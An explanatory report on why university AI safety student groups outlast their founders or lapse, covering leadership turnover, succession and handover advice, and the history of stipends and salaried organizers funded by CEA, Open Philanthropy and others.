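# Why some AI safety student groups outlast their founders and others lapse

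## How AI safety student groups work and why their leaders keep changing

An AI safety student group is a university club whose members learn about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as deliberate misuse and the loss of human control, and look for ways to reduce them, often as a career. Many of these clubs began inside effective altruism (EA) groups, which are student groups about doing the most good. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, estimated in 2026 that 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group. It also cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The Initiative has an interest in promoting these groups, but the survey helps explain why funders care what happens to student clubs.

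Leaders of AI safety student groups graduate within a few years, and employers in the field often hire them before then. Some groups have outlasted several sets of leaders, while others stopped when one set left. Organizers and funders variously attribute the difference to whether the old leaders prepared new ones, whether anyone was paid, how strongly AI safety jobs drew leaders away, and whether the group had help from off campus. Most of the evidence comes from organizers' accounts of their own groups, and people probably write less about groups that lapsed than about ones that did well.

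### A group's year

Students look for clubs in the first weeks of autumn, so groups advertise hardest then. In a retrospective on the 2025–26 academic year, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative advises other groups to advertise everywhere during these weeks and to find out which mailing lists they can use. The advertising directs students to the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks. Most groups find their members through this course.

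MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), the student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, closed applications for its autumn 2026 course on September 23 and began the course the following week, according to its *Get Involved* page. Sections of about ten fellows meet two facilitators over dinner once a week for eight weeks, with no homework. They discuss how fast AI is advancing, the evidence that AI systems can end up with aims their makers did not intend, technical remedies, policy and careers. Harvard's group, AISST, runs a course of the same length every semester and again in summer. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* took applications for spring 2026 until February 4. Applications and courses therefore run twice in an academic year, though at Georgia Tech the autumn round drew about twice as many applications as the spring one.

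Many participants leave before the first course ends, but groups offer more activities to those who stay. Columbia's group, CAIAC, runs a second course, the *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, mainly for people who have just finished the first. It involves a weekly ninety-minute meeting and about three hours of independent work. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative held eight talks in 2025–26 and ran a reading group for graduate students that drew about eight people a session. MAIA and its Harvard counterpart take students and working researchers on a weekend retreat each semester. Research projects seem to be the hardest of these activities to sustain. The Georgia Tech group expects two of the six projects it organized and mentored itself to produce something publishable, and it attributes the difficulty mainly to participants and managers not having time.

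Most student groups go dormant in summer, but the larger ones keep some activities running. MAIA moves its introductory course online, with one facilitator and about six fellows per section, and helps host intensive machine learning courses outside term.

### Who does the work

Students do most of the work of running AI safety student groups. Georgia Tech described its group in April 2026 as "entirely student-run", with a ten-member board and a few faculty advisors. The two co-directors were then in their second and third years. Organizers, the people who plan and run a group's activities, are usually volunteers with full course loads. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv thank nine Georgia Tech teammates for "volunteering countless hours despite busy schedules". Some groups also have paid organizers, who are students or graduates receiving a stipend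 or salary.

Much of the work is dull. Organizers write to speakers two or three months ahead, book the room, order food, read applications, keep the accounts and lead the discussions. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, an organizer in Christchurch, New Zealand, put part of this work at about 150 hours for an eight-week course that around nine people attended each week. That is about ten hours a week over a fifteen-week semester. A group that reuses last year's course would need fewer hours, which is one reason it matters whether the previous organizers left their materials behind.

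Participants usually become organizers through the fellowship. At MAIA, fellows who have finished the course can apply for membership, which the executive board decides case by case. Members then help run workshops and discussions, and the strongest lead the next round of the course. The Georgia Tech group gives prospective organizers a two-week work trial to see who answers messages and finishes tasks, and pairs each newcomer with an experienced organizer for short, regular conversations. Recruitment can also be much faster. Yixiong Hao, one of the Georgia Tech directors, went to dinner with a student named Parv on a Tuesday night and brought him in as an organizer within about a week. Parv has since become chief of staff at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. The group counts this as a success, even though it lost an organizer.

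New groups have no past fellows to recruit. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how the founders of the University of British Columbia's group found their first colleagues by asking around at events, at the EA club and in online channels. The group ended its first academic year with a leadership team of twelve and about fifty participants.

Three organizations outside the universities appear often in the history of these groups. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Kairos, a nonprofit started in mid-2024, took over funding most university AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy in July 2025. It combines this funding with mentorship in the Pathfinder Fellowship, a program for organizers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) promotes effective altruism and supports hundreds of local EA groups.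 That work has produced some of the most thorough written advice on changing leaders.

### Why leaders keep changing

*Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, an essay about EA groups, attributes their fragility to four features of undergraduate life: high turnover, little time for organizers to gain expertise, the summer break, and the lack of any management training. None of these depends on a group's subject, so they should apply to AI safety groups too.

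The essay puts turnover at roughly 25% of potential members a year, the rate implied by a four-year degree. Shorter degrees mean faster turnover: a third of students leave each year on a three-year degree, half on a two-year master's, and all on a one-year master's. These shorter degrees especially matter for AI safety groups because the groups welcome graduate students. At Georgia Tech, master's students took more than a quarter of the fellowship places in 2025–26. Turnover among organizers is also higher than 25%, because becoming an organizer takes time and so organizers tend to be older than members.

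In *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, written after two months of research with university organizers as a CEA contractor, Antonio Azevedo argues that by the time students know the subject well enough to lead, they cannot lead for long. A student who joins the introductory fellowship in the autumn of the second year of a four-year degree and helps with events that spring can take charge in the third year at the earliest. In the fourth year, that student should be stepping back so that somebody else can learn the job, which leaves about a year to lead. At some universities, many students also spend part of the third year abroad, which interrupts even that year.

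Summer makes things worse. A team that takes over in spring gets a few weeks of practice, then three quiet months, and then has to run the autumn recruitment on which the rest of the year depends, when it has the least experience. Azevedo reports that quality commonly drops just after a change of leaders, perhaps temporarily, and attributes this to inexperience and to problems with logistics and strategy. He bases this on interviews and mentors' impressions and claims only moderate confidence, but a drop is what one would expect when new leaders have never managed anything before and their predecessors leave with most of what they learned.

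Besides graduating, students leave because of exams, lost interest or a job. The job is often direct work, meaning research, policy or operations work on AI safety rather than recruiting others to it. Azevedo lists direct work among the things that draw away likely successors, and Kairos reported in 2026 that more of the promising people in its programs were making risky moves into the field, some by dropping out of university. The number of organizers who leave early each year is unknown.

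### The arithmetic of departure

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much team size matters. If an organizer has a 25% chance of graduating in any year and an independent 25% chance of leaving for some other reason, the chance of staying that year is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so the chance of going is about 44%.

A group with one organizer then has a 44% chance of losing its whole team within the year. If organizers leave independently of one another, the chance is 0.44 × 0.44, or about 19%, with two organizers and about 8% with three. Over four years, if the team returns to full size every autumn, a one-person group has a 90% chance of losing everybody at least once, compared with about 30% for a three-person group. Founders usually start as the only organizer, "with no one beside you", as the AI Safety Seeding Initiative puts it.

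Departures are often not independent, though, because people start clubs with their friends, who are often in the same year. Suppose the three organizers are classmates. In each of the first three years, the chance of losing all three is under 2%, because every one of them would have to leave early. In the fourth year they all graduate, so the chance is 100%. The average over the four years is about 26%, three times the figure for independent departures, even though each organizer is no more likely to leave. Nearly all of that risk falls in the fourth year, so the group looks very safe until its organizers graduate.

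In August 2026, two students set out to revive the AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania. One of them writes in *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn* that both are about to begin their second year, so on a four-year course they will graduate together in 2029. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* tells leaders to check whether they will all graduate at the same time and, if so, to look hard for someone in a lower year. With one organizer each in the second, third and fourth years, the chance of losing the whole team falls to about 6%, for as long as the group can maintain that spread.

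Early departures can also happen close together. When a grant ends, it affects everyone it paid, and an organizer who takes a job in the field may well recommend a friend for the next opening.

These calculations don't count new organizers. A group can lose its entire team and carry on if the departing organizers managed both succession and handover. Azevedo distinguishes succession, which is finding and choosing the next leader, from handover, which is passing on the knowledge, contacts, accounts and duties once that leader is in place. A group that keeps one organizer may still close, since a single student may be unable to do the work of three. The 44% is therefore the chance that a one-person group will need to replace its only organizer within a year, and its chance of closing depends on whether it finds a replacement.

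### How to tell that a group has lapsed

From here on, a lapsed group is one that has stopped running activities, even if it still has a web page, mailing list or registration. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* uses a broader term, "fizzling out", which also covers groups that still meet but are no longer worth attending. That may be closer to what organizers fear, but outsiders can hardly check whether a group is worth attending.

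A group can appear to have lapsed when it has not. A group that does nothing between June and August is on holiday, and a quiet spring may only mean that the leaders had exams. An autumn without a fellowship or any other event is much more worrying, because the group has missed its main chance to find members. After a merger, a group's activities continue under another club's name. Groups also change their own names. For example, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative became the Cambridge Long View Initiative, and anyone searching for the old name could easily conclude that the group had closed.

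It is at least as easy to mistake a lapsed group for an active one as the reverse. A website takes little work to make and even less to leave up. The British Columbia founders made theirs in less than a day and recommend having one because it makes a group "look official". The students who restarted Pennsylvania's group say the earlier one was "quite active until late 2024", but its page, *The hub for AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania*, was still online in August 2026, written in the present tense. *In-person AI safety communities*, a worldwide directory, still listed the group as "Semi-active" on March 30, 2026. Some remnant may have been meeting, but the students who revived the group had to regain access to its email, its Slack workspace and its page on the university's club site, which suggests that nobody was in charge. Robertson, one of the directory's maintainers, writes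 in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* that such lists "generally become outdated over time", and his team checks this one every three months. The lack of a website doesn't show that a group has lapsed either, since the same directory rates a group in Utrecht "Very active" and notes that it has none.

University records are also slow to show that a group has lapsed. Under Georgia Tech's *Annual Registration* rules, a club's incoming officers complete a training quiz and a form each spring, and a staff advisor submits another form. The listed steps don't include holding events. A club that misses one deadline faces suspension, and it becomes "inactive" only after missing two years in a row. If a club registered in March 2026 and its organizers left that May without successors taking up the work, it would stay in good standing until April 2027 and would not count as inactive until spring 2028. WashU's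 *Re-registration for undergraduate student groups* sets a similar calendar, in which registering in spring keeps a group active for the whole of the next academic year. At Georgia Tech, registration does show that somebody agreed to be the next president, because outgoing officers may not complete it.

A club can keep its name after almost everything else about it has changed. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association, a general AI club rather than a safety group, was down to about five members when students rebuilt it over a summer under the same name. Its co-president told the Yale Daily News that the result was a "functionally new" organization. At the University of Arizona, the campus page of SAFEAI, an AI safety club, lists two officers, five members and no events. The club may never have met, or it may meet every week and announce its meetings elsewhere.

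Dated records are better evidence that a group is active. These include a call for applications with a deadline, a talk with a speaker and a date, or a new list of fellows, though a call for applications shows only that someone intended to run a course. The most useful accounts come from people who ran the group, or who tried to join it and found nobody there.

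## The view that groups lapse because no successor was prepared

People who have watched student groups stop often say that the leader left and nobody was ready to take over. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* argues that persuading organizers that succession matters won't stop EA groups from fizzling out, because they already agree. It attributes the problem to leaders who never get round to planning or start too late for it to do any good. This is plausible for students with full course loads. Unlike a fellowship that begins on Monday, succession has no deadline until the leader's last spring, when they also have exams and job applications.

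According to the essay, some of what a departing leader knows comes only with experience and isn't worth explaining. But a checklist for organizing a retreat or advertising a fellowship saves the next leader hours that can go into improving the program. Without such records, every new team starts roughly where the founders did, and several restarts could wear down a group that would have survived one.

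*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, is advice for organizers who expect AI to be able to do most human work within a few years. These organizers have less reason than most to care about a club's distant future, but it still recommends succession planning, partly because finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

The best success story for this view is Stanford's EA group. Kuhan Jeyapragasan's *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) describes how the group had only one real organizer, Jake McKinnon, for several years and offered little beyond a poorly attended weekly discussion. In 2019 McKinnon began spending a lot of time with a few newcomers who were curious but not much involved, often over dinner, talking about what the group could achieve. One of them, Jeyapragasan, took over and within a year had five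 to ten dedicated organizers.

McKinnon, however, started less than a year before graduating, later than people usually advise, and he calls the delay his biggest regret of college. Jeyapragasan also had a grant to run the group, which may explain much of the growth, and spent about 40 hours a week on EA while finishing a master's degree. The story is good evidence for talking to newcomers but weak evidence for starting early.

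### CEA's research on succession

In its review of 2023–24, CEA called incomplete handover a common problem for university groups, and it hired Azevedo to find out why leadership changes go badly. Azevedo conducted "several" interviews with organizers (he doesn't give the exact number) and gathered feedback from CEA's university groups team and from mentors in its Organizer Support Program, which pairs student leaders with experienced organizers before term. He describes his recommendations as best guesses, held with moderate confidence, and warns that it is hard to generalize from one group to another. The recommendations address four ways a leadership change can fail.

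Some leaders assume that whoever seems keenest will take over, or have too few one-to-one conversations to know which members might be suitable. Others underestimate how long it takes to find a successor. They probably discover the problem only when they are about to leave, because the keen member has other plans and there is no time to interest anyone else.

Leaders who foresee the need for a successor can still overrate the person they have in mind. Azevedo describes organizers who know that succession is slow for other groups but think theirs is an exception. Once they have a candidate, they treat the matter as settled, without finding out why the candidate agreed, what the candidate thinks the group is for or what else the candidate is considering. They may also never explain why they think the work is worth doing. The candidate can then withdraw at the last moment, or accept the title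 and do little, and the group has lost months it could have spent looking for someone else.

A good successor may also get a bad handover. If it is rushed, the new leader can't open the group's documents, spends money badly, or doesn't know whom to approach in the faculty and the student activities office. New leaders who haven't worked out what they want the group to do are likely to recruit poorly at the autumn fair, which leaves the group with fewer members all year. Some outgoing leaders also ignore their successor's ideas, which leaves the successor frustrated and less willing to spend time on the group.

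Finally, leaders can follow general advice that doesn't suit their own university. Where many third-year students go abroad, for example, the group has to look for successors earlier or among other students. Azevedo sensibly recommends an outside mentor, who may notice such problems sooner. But this kind of failure explains less than the other three, because one can blame almost any lapse that follows careful planning on some local problem that nobody addressed.

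### The recommended procedure

Azevedo advises leaders to start planning for a successor 12 to 18 months before they fully step down. They should list what they don't yet know, such as who might take over and whether those people want to, and set rough dates for finding out.

Over the next few months, leaders meet members one to one, especially those who are interested but not yet closely involved, and talk about why running a group is worthwhile. They also make small requests of members to help see who enjoys responsibility. *Some advice for starting up an EA uni group bureaucracy* (2024), by the founder of an EA group at the University of Bath, describes a member who made a dessert for one session and later seemed more comfortable taking on proper committee work. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* warns against simply picking the most enthusiastic person, who may not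 be good at managing a group.

Once there is a successor, the leader hands over duties a few at a time, perhaps the fellowship first and then the weekly meetings. The two meet every week and do the work together. Azevedo thinks outgoing leaders often neglect this shared work in favor of logistics, and that it may matter most for passing on their motivation. He also recommends a document that explains how to run the group, and advises against spending long on designing the committee.

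By the last term, the old leader should only be giving advice. Yale's EA group has its main organizer move to an advisory role for the whole final year, and its members say this has increased what the group can do. Azevedo suggests that a leader with a summer before the final year could use it for the handover. Those months are quiet, and the old leader is still on campus to help with autumn recruitment.

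### The calendar

Whether a student can follow this advice depends on the length of the degree. The table shows when the search should begin for students who start in September 2026. Azevedo counts back from the date the leader fully gives up the job, which is assumed in the middle column to be the end of the period in charge. The Bath founder counts back from graduation, so the search starts later if the leader stays on as an adviser.

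| Degree | In charge | Search begins, counting from the end of that period | Search begins, counting from graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, leading in the third | September 2028 to May 2029 | November 2027 to May 2028 | November 2028 to May 2029 |
| Three years, leading in the second | September 2027 to June 2028 | December 2026 to June 2027 | December 2027 to June 2028 |
| Three years, leading in the third | September 2028 to June 2029 | December 2027 to June 2028 | the same |
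| One-year master's | September 2026 to September 2027 | March to September 2026 | the same |

Under the stricter count, a student on a four-year degree should start looking for a successor before taking office. If the student joined the introductory fellowship in the autumn of the second year, the search could start before they had finished it. The successor, who is to lead in their own third year, would be a first-year student at the time. Counting from graduation allows a later start, but the search should still begin as early as two months into the job. Waiting until May would leave only the summer to find someone before the fourth year, when the successor is supposed to take over.

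A three-year degree, the usual length in England, leaves no spare year. A student who takes the fellowship in the second year can lead only in the third, and then has no time left to advise a successor. Leading in the second year solves that problem, but the student has to take the fellowship on arrival and start looking for a successor within months of finishing it. Handing over at Christmas in the final year is a possible compromise, though a student who leads for the calendar year 2028 would still need to start looking between June and December 2027, before taking office.

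If a leader serves for a year or less, a search for a successor that starts at least a year before the term ends must start on or before the leader's first day.

Master's students on one-year courses can follow the rule only by starting in their first week. A group that depends on them needs an undergraduate or a doctoral student to continue the search, or it has to find successors who have not yet arrived at the university. The Bath founder recommends advertising for successors at conferences and in online channels, where prospective students may see the notice. The founder met the group's next chair at a workshop, and calls this lucky but thinks searching widely helped.

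Organizations with no connection to EA give similar advice without the arithmetic. *Chapter leadership*, a guide for volunteer groups on California State University, Northridge's website, tells leaders to start looking for a successor as soon as they take over. Transition Network's *Succession for Long Term Success*, written for community groups, passes on a recommendation that anyone who takes on a responsible role should start looking for a deputy immediately.

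The full procedure is a lot to ask of a new group. The founder of the Bath group was working about 15 hours a week, mostly alone, and found it intimidating. A first-year group may have a tiny committee whose members all graduate soon and never received a handover themselves. The founder advises aiming for the ideal but accepting a transition that is good enough.

### A planned handover that went wrong

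Guney Turker founded a vegan club and an EA group for students at a university in Turkey, and later handed both over. The EA group's handover went smoothly, but the vegan club's did not, even though Turker had made succession a top priority. Turker's *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession* (2024) describes what happened.

Turker first planned to leave behind trained volunteers and good systems, so that the volunteers could run the club together. This failed because nobody took the first step and people weren't sure what they were allowed to do. Turker then looked for a leader among about ten motivated volunteers, but good volunteers didn't necessarily want to run the club. Some had other priorities, and leading would have taken far more of their time.

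One volunteer looked suitable because she was responsible and proactive, but she worried about her schoolwork and didn't want to be visible. Turker kept encouraging her, partly because there was nobody else, but never told her she was the intended successor for fear of scaring her off. She lost interest and eventually left. A frank conversation at the start might have revealed that she didn't want the job. Turker had also searched mainly among first-year students who came to events. The person who finally took over was a friend of a friend who was not a first-year and had not been involved in the club.

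Turker, the founder, kept calling meetings, drafting plans and assigning tasks even with a willing successor in place. Turker had recruited all the other members, so they rarely challenged Turker's proposals. They also waited for Turker to step in when something went wrong, which left the new leader little chance to lead. Turker traces this behavior to two deeper mistakes: treating the club's survival as proof of personal worth and not trusting other people to run it. When Turker started talking less in meetings, the others began to offer ideas and became more motivated.

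Several of these errors match Azevedo's list, particularly misjudging a candidate's motivation and leaving a successor no room for new ideas. But the account also counts against the view that preparation decides the outcome. Turker did plan, but spent months on the wrong person. The usual recommendation, one-to-one talks with existing members, would not have found the eventual leader, because she wasn't a member. The club also survived a messy, slow and painful handover, and at the time of writing it was running events that Turker thought were great.

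The same person managed the handovers of both the vegan club and the EA group, and Turker credits lessons from the vegan club for the EA group's smoother handover. That may well be right, but the groups had different subjects and different members, and the EA group may simply have had a better candidate. Turker says that in both cases the new leader found the job easier to accept because a team was already there to help, which suggests that training volunteers under the first plan still helped.

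### How well the view holds up

Taken literally, the claim that groups lapse because they had no successor is close to true by definition. If a group stops when its last leader leaves, nobody took over. The claim is informative only if an earlier or better search would have found someone willing and able to lead, which is much harder to show.

Azevedo had no comparison group, so his interviews can't show that groups lapse because no successor was prepared. If 80% of lapsed groups had never made a succession plan, but neither had 80% of surviving groups, planning would have made no visible difference. Neither Azevedo nor CEA's review gives such figures. CEA could have collected them by recording which of the 66 groups it accepted into its support program in autumn 2024 had chosen a successor, then checking two years later which were still running. Azevedo's material also came largely through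 CEA's support program, so it probably includes little from groups that had already disappeared.

As Azevedo acknowledges, sometimes there is nobody to prepare. The founders of the University of British Columbia's AI safety group started it in their final year and knew from the beginning that they would need successors, but they write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that finding them was hard. Of the 32 people they accepted onto their autumn course, only one wanted to lead a section in the spring. They did find successors, so their early awareness may have helped. The Oxford group had recruited people who liked research, and few of them wanted to organize anything, according to *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*.

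A defender of the view can answer that leaders are partly responsible for a shortage of candidates. When Stanford's EA group first ran its fellowship, it put 15 to 20 people in one weekly discussion, and only one became more involved afterwards. Jeyapragasan then switched to sections of two to five fellows per organizer, and between one and three fellows became highly engaged organizers every quarter. This answer is plausible, though Jeyapragasan's 40-hour weeks may have mattered as much as the smaller sections. If it is right, finding a successor begins with the design of the introductory course, long before anyone discusses leadership.

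Healthy groups may also find it easier to prepare successors. A group with fifty participants and a board of ten has several people who could lead and enough people to write things down, while someone running a group alone has neither. Healthy groups also survive more easily, so planning and survival would go together even if planning had no effect. At Yale, the main organizer can step down for the whole final year only if someone else is ready by then, so this tradition may be a result of the group's strength as well as a source of it.

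A successor chosen early may leave before taking over. Suppose, as in the invented example in the previous section, that a student has a 25% chance each year of leaving for some reason other than graduation. A successor chosen 18 months ahead then has about a 35% chance of leaving before the handover. With two candidates who leave independently, the chance of losing both is about 12%. Jeyapragasan recommends having one or two dedicated members who could keep the group going for three years or more, and on these numbers two is much safer than one.

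The calendar also works only if leaders know when they will leave. A student who plans to hand over in May but takes a job in October leaves the group with a half-finished search. A deputy chosen at the start of the year would help far more in that case, as would an up-to-date record of passwords, contacts and duties. The British Columbia founders recommend that every member of the team write such a record before the academic year ends. Turker's experience suggests that good records won't keep a group running when nobody wants to lead it, but they could help somebody restart it. The Bath founder thinks that letting a group hibernate for a year may be acceptable if no successor appears, since it can pass on what it learned about the university to the next student who wants to try.

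## The view that groups need paid organizers

A student who is willing to lead a group and gets a good handover may still not have time to run it. A reader commenting on a notice to organizers from CEA (2024) cites a *Guardian* report that 56% of full-time undergraduates in the UK had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. The founder of the Bath EA group spent about 15 hours a week on organizing. Few students can do both and finish a degree, and those who need the money will probably choose the paid work.

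Pay could give such students the time to organize. Supporters also hope it would provide continuity, since a salaried graduate doesn't have to leave when the final-year students do. They hope, too, that a paid organizer would keep the accounts and book rooms during exams.

Funding for organizers can be a stipend or a salary. A stipend pays a student to work part-time during a degree, which can give the group more of the student's time, but only until the student graduates. A salary pays someone, usually a graduate, to run a group or support the students who run it. This could keep a group going through several graduations if the job lasts longer than a degree.

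### CEA's Campus Specialists

CEA made the most ambitious attempt to put salaried staff on campuses. Its earlier grants to university organizers lasted only a year, and CEA apologized for the results in *A huge opportunity for impact* (2021). Organizers couldn't make long-term plans, some feared losing both their income and their career, and some with part-time grants had to find other jobs as well.

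The Campus Specialist Program, which replaced these grants in autumn 2021, offered jobs at CEA lasting at least two years. A graduate with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the US, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK, and could spend 30% of working hours on other projects. Specialists did not need to have attended the university where they worked. Students could take paid part-time internships.

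CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a staffed center with its own office by 2024. It hoped these centers would never lapse as Stanford's EA group had. That group "went dark in 2016" and had only one active member for the next few years.

The salaries looked cheap next to CEA's estimate of the benefits. CEA valued ten highly engaged alumni at about $80 million, assuming that each would add $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career. It noted that the true figure was lower because some of them would have found this work anyway. Almost any salary is worth paying on assumptions like these, so the estimate gives little help in deciding whether a group needs an employee or could do nearly as well with volunteers.

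CEA closed the program in 2022, before anyone could have completed a two-year term. It had tried to serve new university groups, established ones, and city and national groups all at once, and thought it had served the established university groups least well. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of CEA's support at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for support from others. Weekly remote management calls had helped less than CEA expected.

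CEA said that the closure changed who would provide the money and that it still believed in the work. That may be true, but the dozen staffed centers never came about in the form it had planned. By late 2024 CEA was paying only two full-time organizers of university EA groups. The program ended too early to show whether salaries keep a group going.

### Stipends for students

Open Philanthropy took over with the University Organizer Fellowship, which was open to AI safety groups as well as EA groups at any university in the world. Bergal and Zabel, who announced it in August 2022, described organizing as demanding work that students do without a full-time manager, often on top of other responsibilities. They had also heard that low pay had put off promising people, some of whom did something else instead. A separate program, the Century Fellowship, offered a few people, including exceptional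 full-time organizers, more than $100,000 a year for two years.

The hourly rates fell over time. The table converts the annual ranges that Open Philanthropy first used into hourly ones, assuming a 40-hour week all year.

| Terms | US undergraduates | Other part-time organizers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | about $22–38 an hour | about $29–46 an hour |
| Late 2024 | $21–27 an hour | $25–32 an hour |
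| 2025 | no new stipends | $25–32 an hour, graduate students only |

Most recipients were students, and most worked 15 hours a week or less, according to Open Philanthropy. At the late 2024 rates, an undergraduate who worked ten hours a week for a fifteen-week semester would have received between $3,150 and $4,050. Recipients could spend up to a tenth of their paid time studying the group's subject. The fellowship also covered group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. It paid some organizers to work full-time, typically starting at $5,500 to $7,000 a month in the US, plus money for health insurance.

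By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated, and by April 2024 it had recommended about $5.9 million for fellows in more than a hundred places. That total includes funding for EA, rationality and other groups, so the amount for AI safety groups alone is unknown. The average is less than $60,000 a place over roughly two years, far too little to have put a full-time employee on every campus.

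Zabel's argument for paying well concerns the quality of groups more than their survival. She supposes that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would make a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling, and judges that this would be worth the money. For an organizer who works ten hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $4,500 a year, so each additional very strong group would cost $90,000 a year, or $270,000 if each group has three such organizers. Whether this is worth it depends on the value placed on the careers that follow. Zabel calls the approach an experiment worth trying for a few years.

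The best evidence on the stipends' effects comes from surveys of the organizers who received them. Open Philanthropy reported in late 2024 that, on average, stipends had substantively but not enormously increased organizers' motivation, hours and sense of their own effectiveness. Some could not have organized at all without the money. I expect recipients to speak well of a stipend, but these organizers also reported drawbacks, which makes their answers more believable.

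None of this measures survival. The survival rate of funded groups would also show little by itself, because Open Philanthropy picked organizers it thought were strong, and their groups might well have lasted longer than others without the funding. A better test would compare organizers who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and see which groups were still running after both sets of organizers had graduated.

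### Staff at Oxford, Cambridge and Boston

A few AI safety groups have had salaried help. Oxford's group began in January 2022 as part of a student AI society, according to *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022), and 65 people soon signed up for its course. Full-time staff who had graduated helped the group that year. Cambridge, where the EA group ran AI safety courses, had similar help.

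Oxford AI Safety Initiative's *About Us* says the Oxford arrangement changed in summer 2024, when the team became an independent organization. A year later it was advertising for its "first employee". It had apparently gone a year without its own staff, although some of its students may have had stipends. The group's *Operations Manager* advertisement of June 2025 describes a job that consisted largely of managing finances, coordinating courses and events, and handling publicity. That makes sense for a group that, according to an earlier organizer, had attracted researchers but few people who wanted to organize.

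By February 2026, Oxford AI Safety Initiative had a program manager working alongside a student president, according to *Meet OAISI's Executive Committee*. An undergraduate who had helped run the group the year before was still advising it. The group therefore had both a paid employee and an overlap between old and new leaders, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub relied more on staff. It had two full-time organizers in early 2025 and wanted a third, according to its *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* application form. Harrison, a co-director, advertised the post at about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The employer was Meridian, a separate organization that also provided the hub's office and operational support. Salaries let a group look for its next leader far beyond its own members. Harrison, for example, had come from Canada and had been doing the job for about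 six months.

But the new contract ran only from March 2025 until that summer, with a "strong likelihood" of renewal for the following year. Undergraduates who take over a volunteer group usually expect to stay longer. The money was limited too. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* page lists a grant of £298,384 for salaries, events and other costs. (It also lists the grant as $589,903, which doesn't match the sterling amount at any recent exchange rate.) Three people on £50,000 each would use up the sterling amount in two years, even if the hub held no events and paid no employment taxes.

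The largest sums went to Boston. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that has worked in the area since late 2022, is the parent organization of MAIA at MIT and AISST at Harvard, according to MAIA. Open Philanthropy's first listed grant to CBAI, for $387,741, covered outreach and teaching, including support for both groups. Open Philanthropy later gave $550,000 for work with Harvard students. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $612,470 in December 2023 for MAIA's running costs and office space, and another $1.17 million in October 2024 for the running costs of both groups.

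These four grants total about $2.7 million. That is nearly half of what the University Organizer Fellowship had recommended for its hundred-odd places by April 2024, although the periods only partly overlap and the Boston grants also paid for things other than people. Any comparison between the Harvard and MIT groups and an ordinary student club has to account for this funding.

Staff at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) do work that students would struggle to fit around their courses. In 2026, CBAI advertised for someone to run the residential workshops it holds with the two student groups five times a year, each for about 40 participants and ten guests, and to increase the number to eight. The *Workshops and Events Lead* advertisement makes this person responsible for the venue, budget, suppliers and guest list, while the student groups help choose participants. The supplier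 contacts therefore aren't lost when a student graduates. Students still lead the groups, and MAIA lists a seven-member executive board and nine other organizers.

### What remains in 2026

Salaried support has lasted better than pay for undergraduates. CBAI was hiring in 2026, and MAIA still lists CBAI as its parent and Coefficient Giving as a funder. Oxford had its program manager at the start of the year. It is unclear whether Cambridge has kept its full-time posts, because the contract advertised in 2025 was short. Organizations with full-time staff can still apply for funding through a general form, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page.

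The University Organizer Fellowship no longer exists. Open Philanthropy stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates at the end of 2024, before Kairos took over the funding. In 2026 Kairos still let graduate students apply for a stipend through its Pathfinder program, but undergraduates could get money only for their group's activities. A paid doctoral student may now be the closest most campuses can get to a long-term employee, since doctoral students are already on campus and usually stay longer than master's students.

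### The case against paying students

The best-known criticism comes from Dave Banerjee, who led Columbia's EA group for a year and then left the EA community. Most of his *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) concerns the pressure on new members to adopt particular beliefs, but one section argues that organizers receive too much money. Banerjee knew Columbia best and had talked to organizers at other selective US universities, but he doesn't claim to know about groups elsewhere.

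He called his own pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the role more seriously. He doubted that stipends made other organizers work much more, since most came from wealthy families and the money removed few obstacles. Students run nearly every other college club without pay, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it learned what he earned. He proposed paying only students who needed the money. Failing that, he would cut the rate to about $15 an hour if Open Philanthropy's survey of organizers showed some benefit, and end the stipends if it showed little or none.

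Jessica McCurdy led the university groups team at CEA, which ran its own smaller stipend scheme. Replying in a personal capacity, she said she thought pay could greatly increase the time that some organizers, though not all, had for their groups. She had worked several part-time jobs in college, and a stipend had let her spend that time organizing. She opted out in her last semester, when she no longer needed it.

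McCurdy agreed that students shouldn't expect pay by default and said that CEA was considering whether to stop offering it. CEA had already started requiring organizers to request their stipends, and it held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the required work. She was sympathetic to paying according to need but thought need was hard to track. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's later announcement suggested checking whether the student receives need-based financial aid or has previously held a part-time job, an imperfect but workable test. The commenter also suggested capping pay at normal campus wages.

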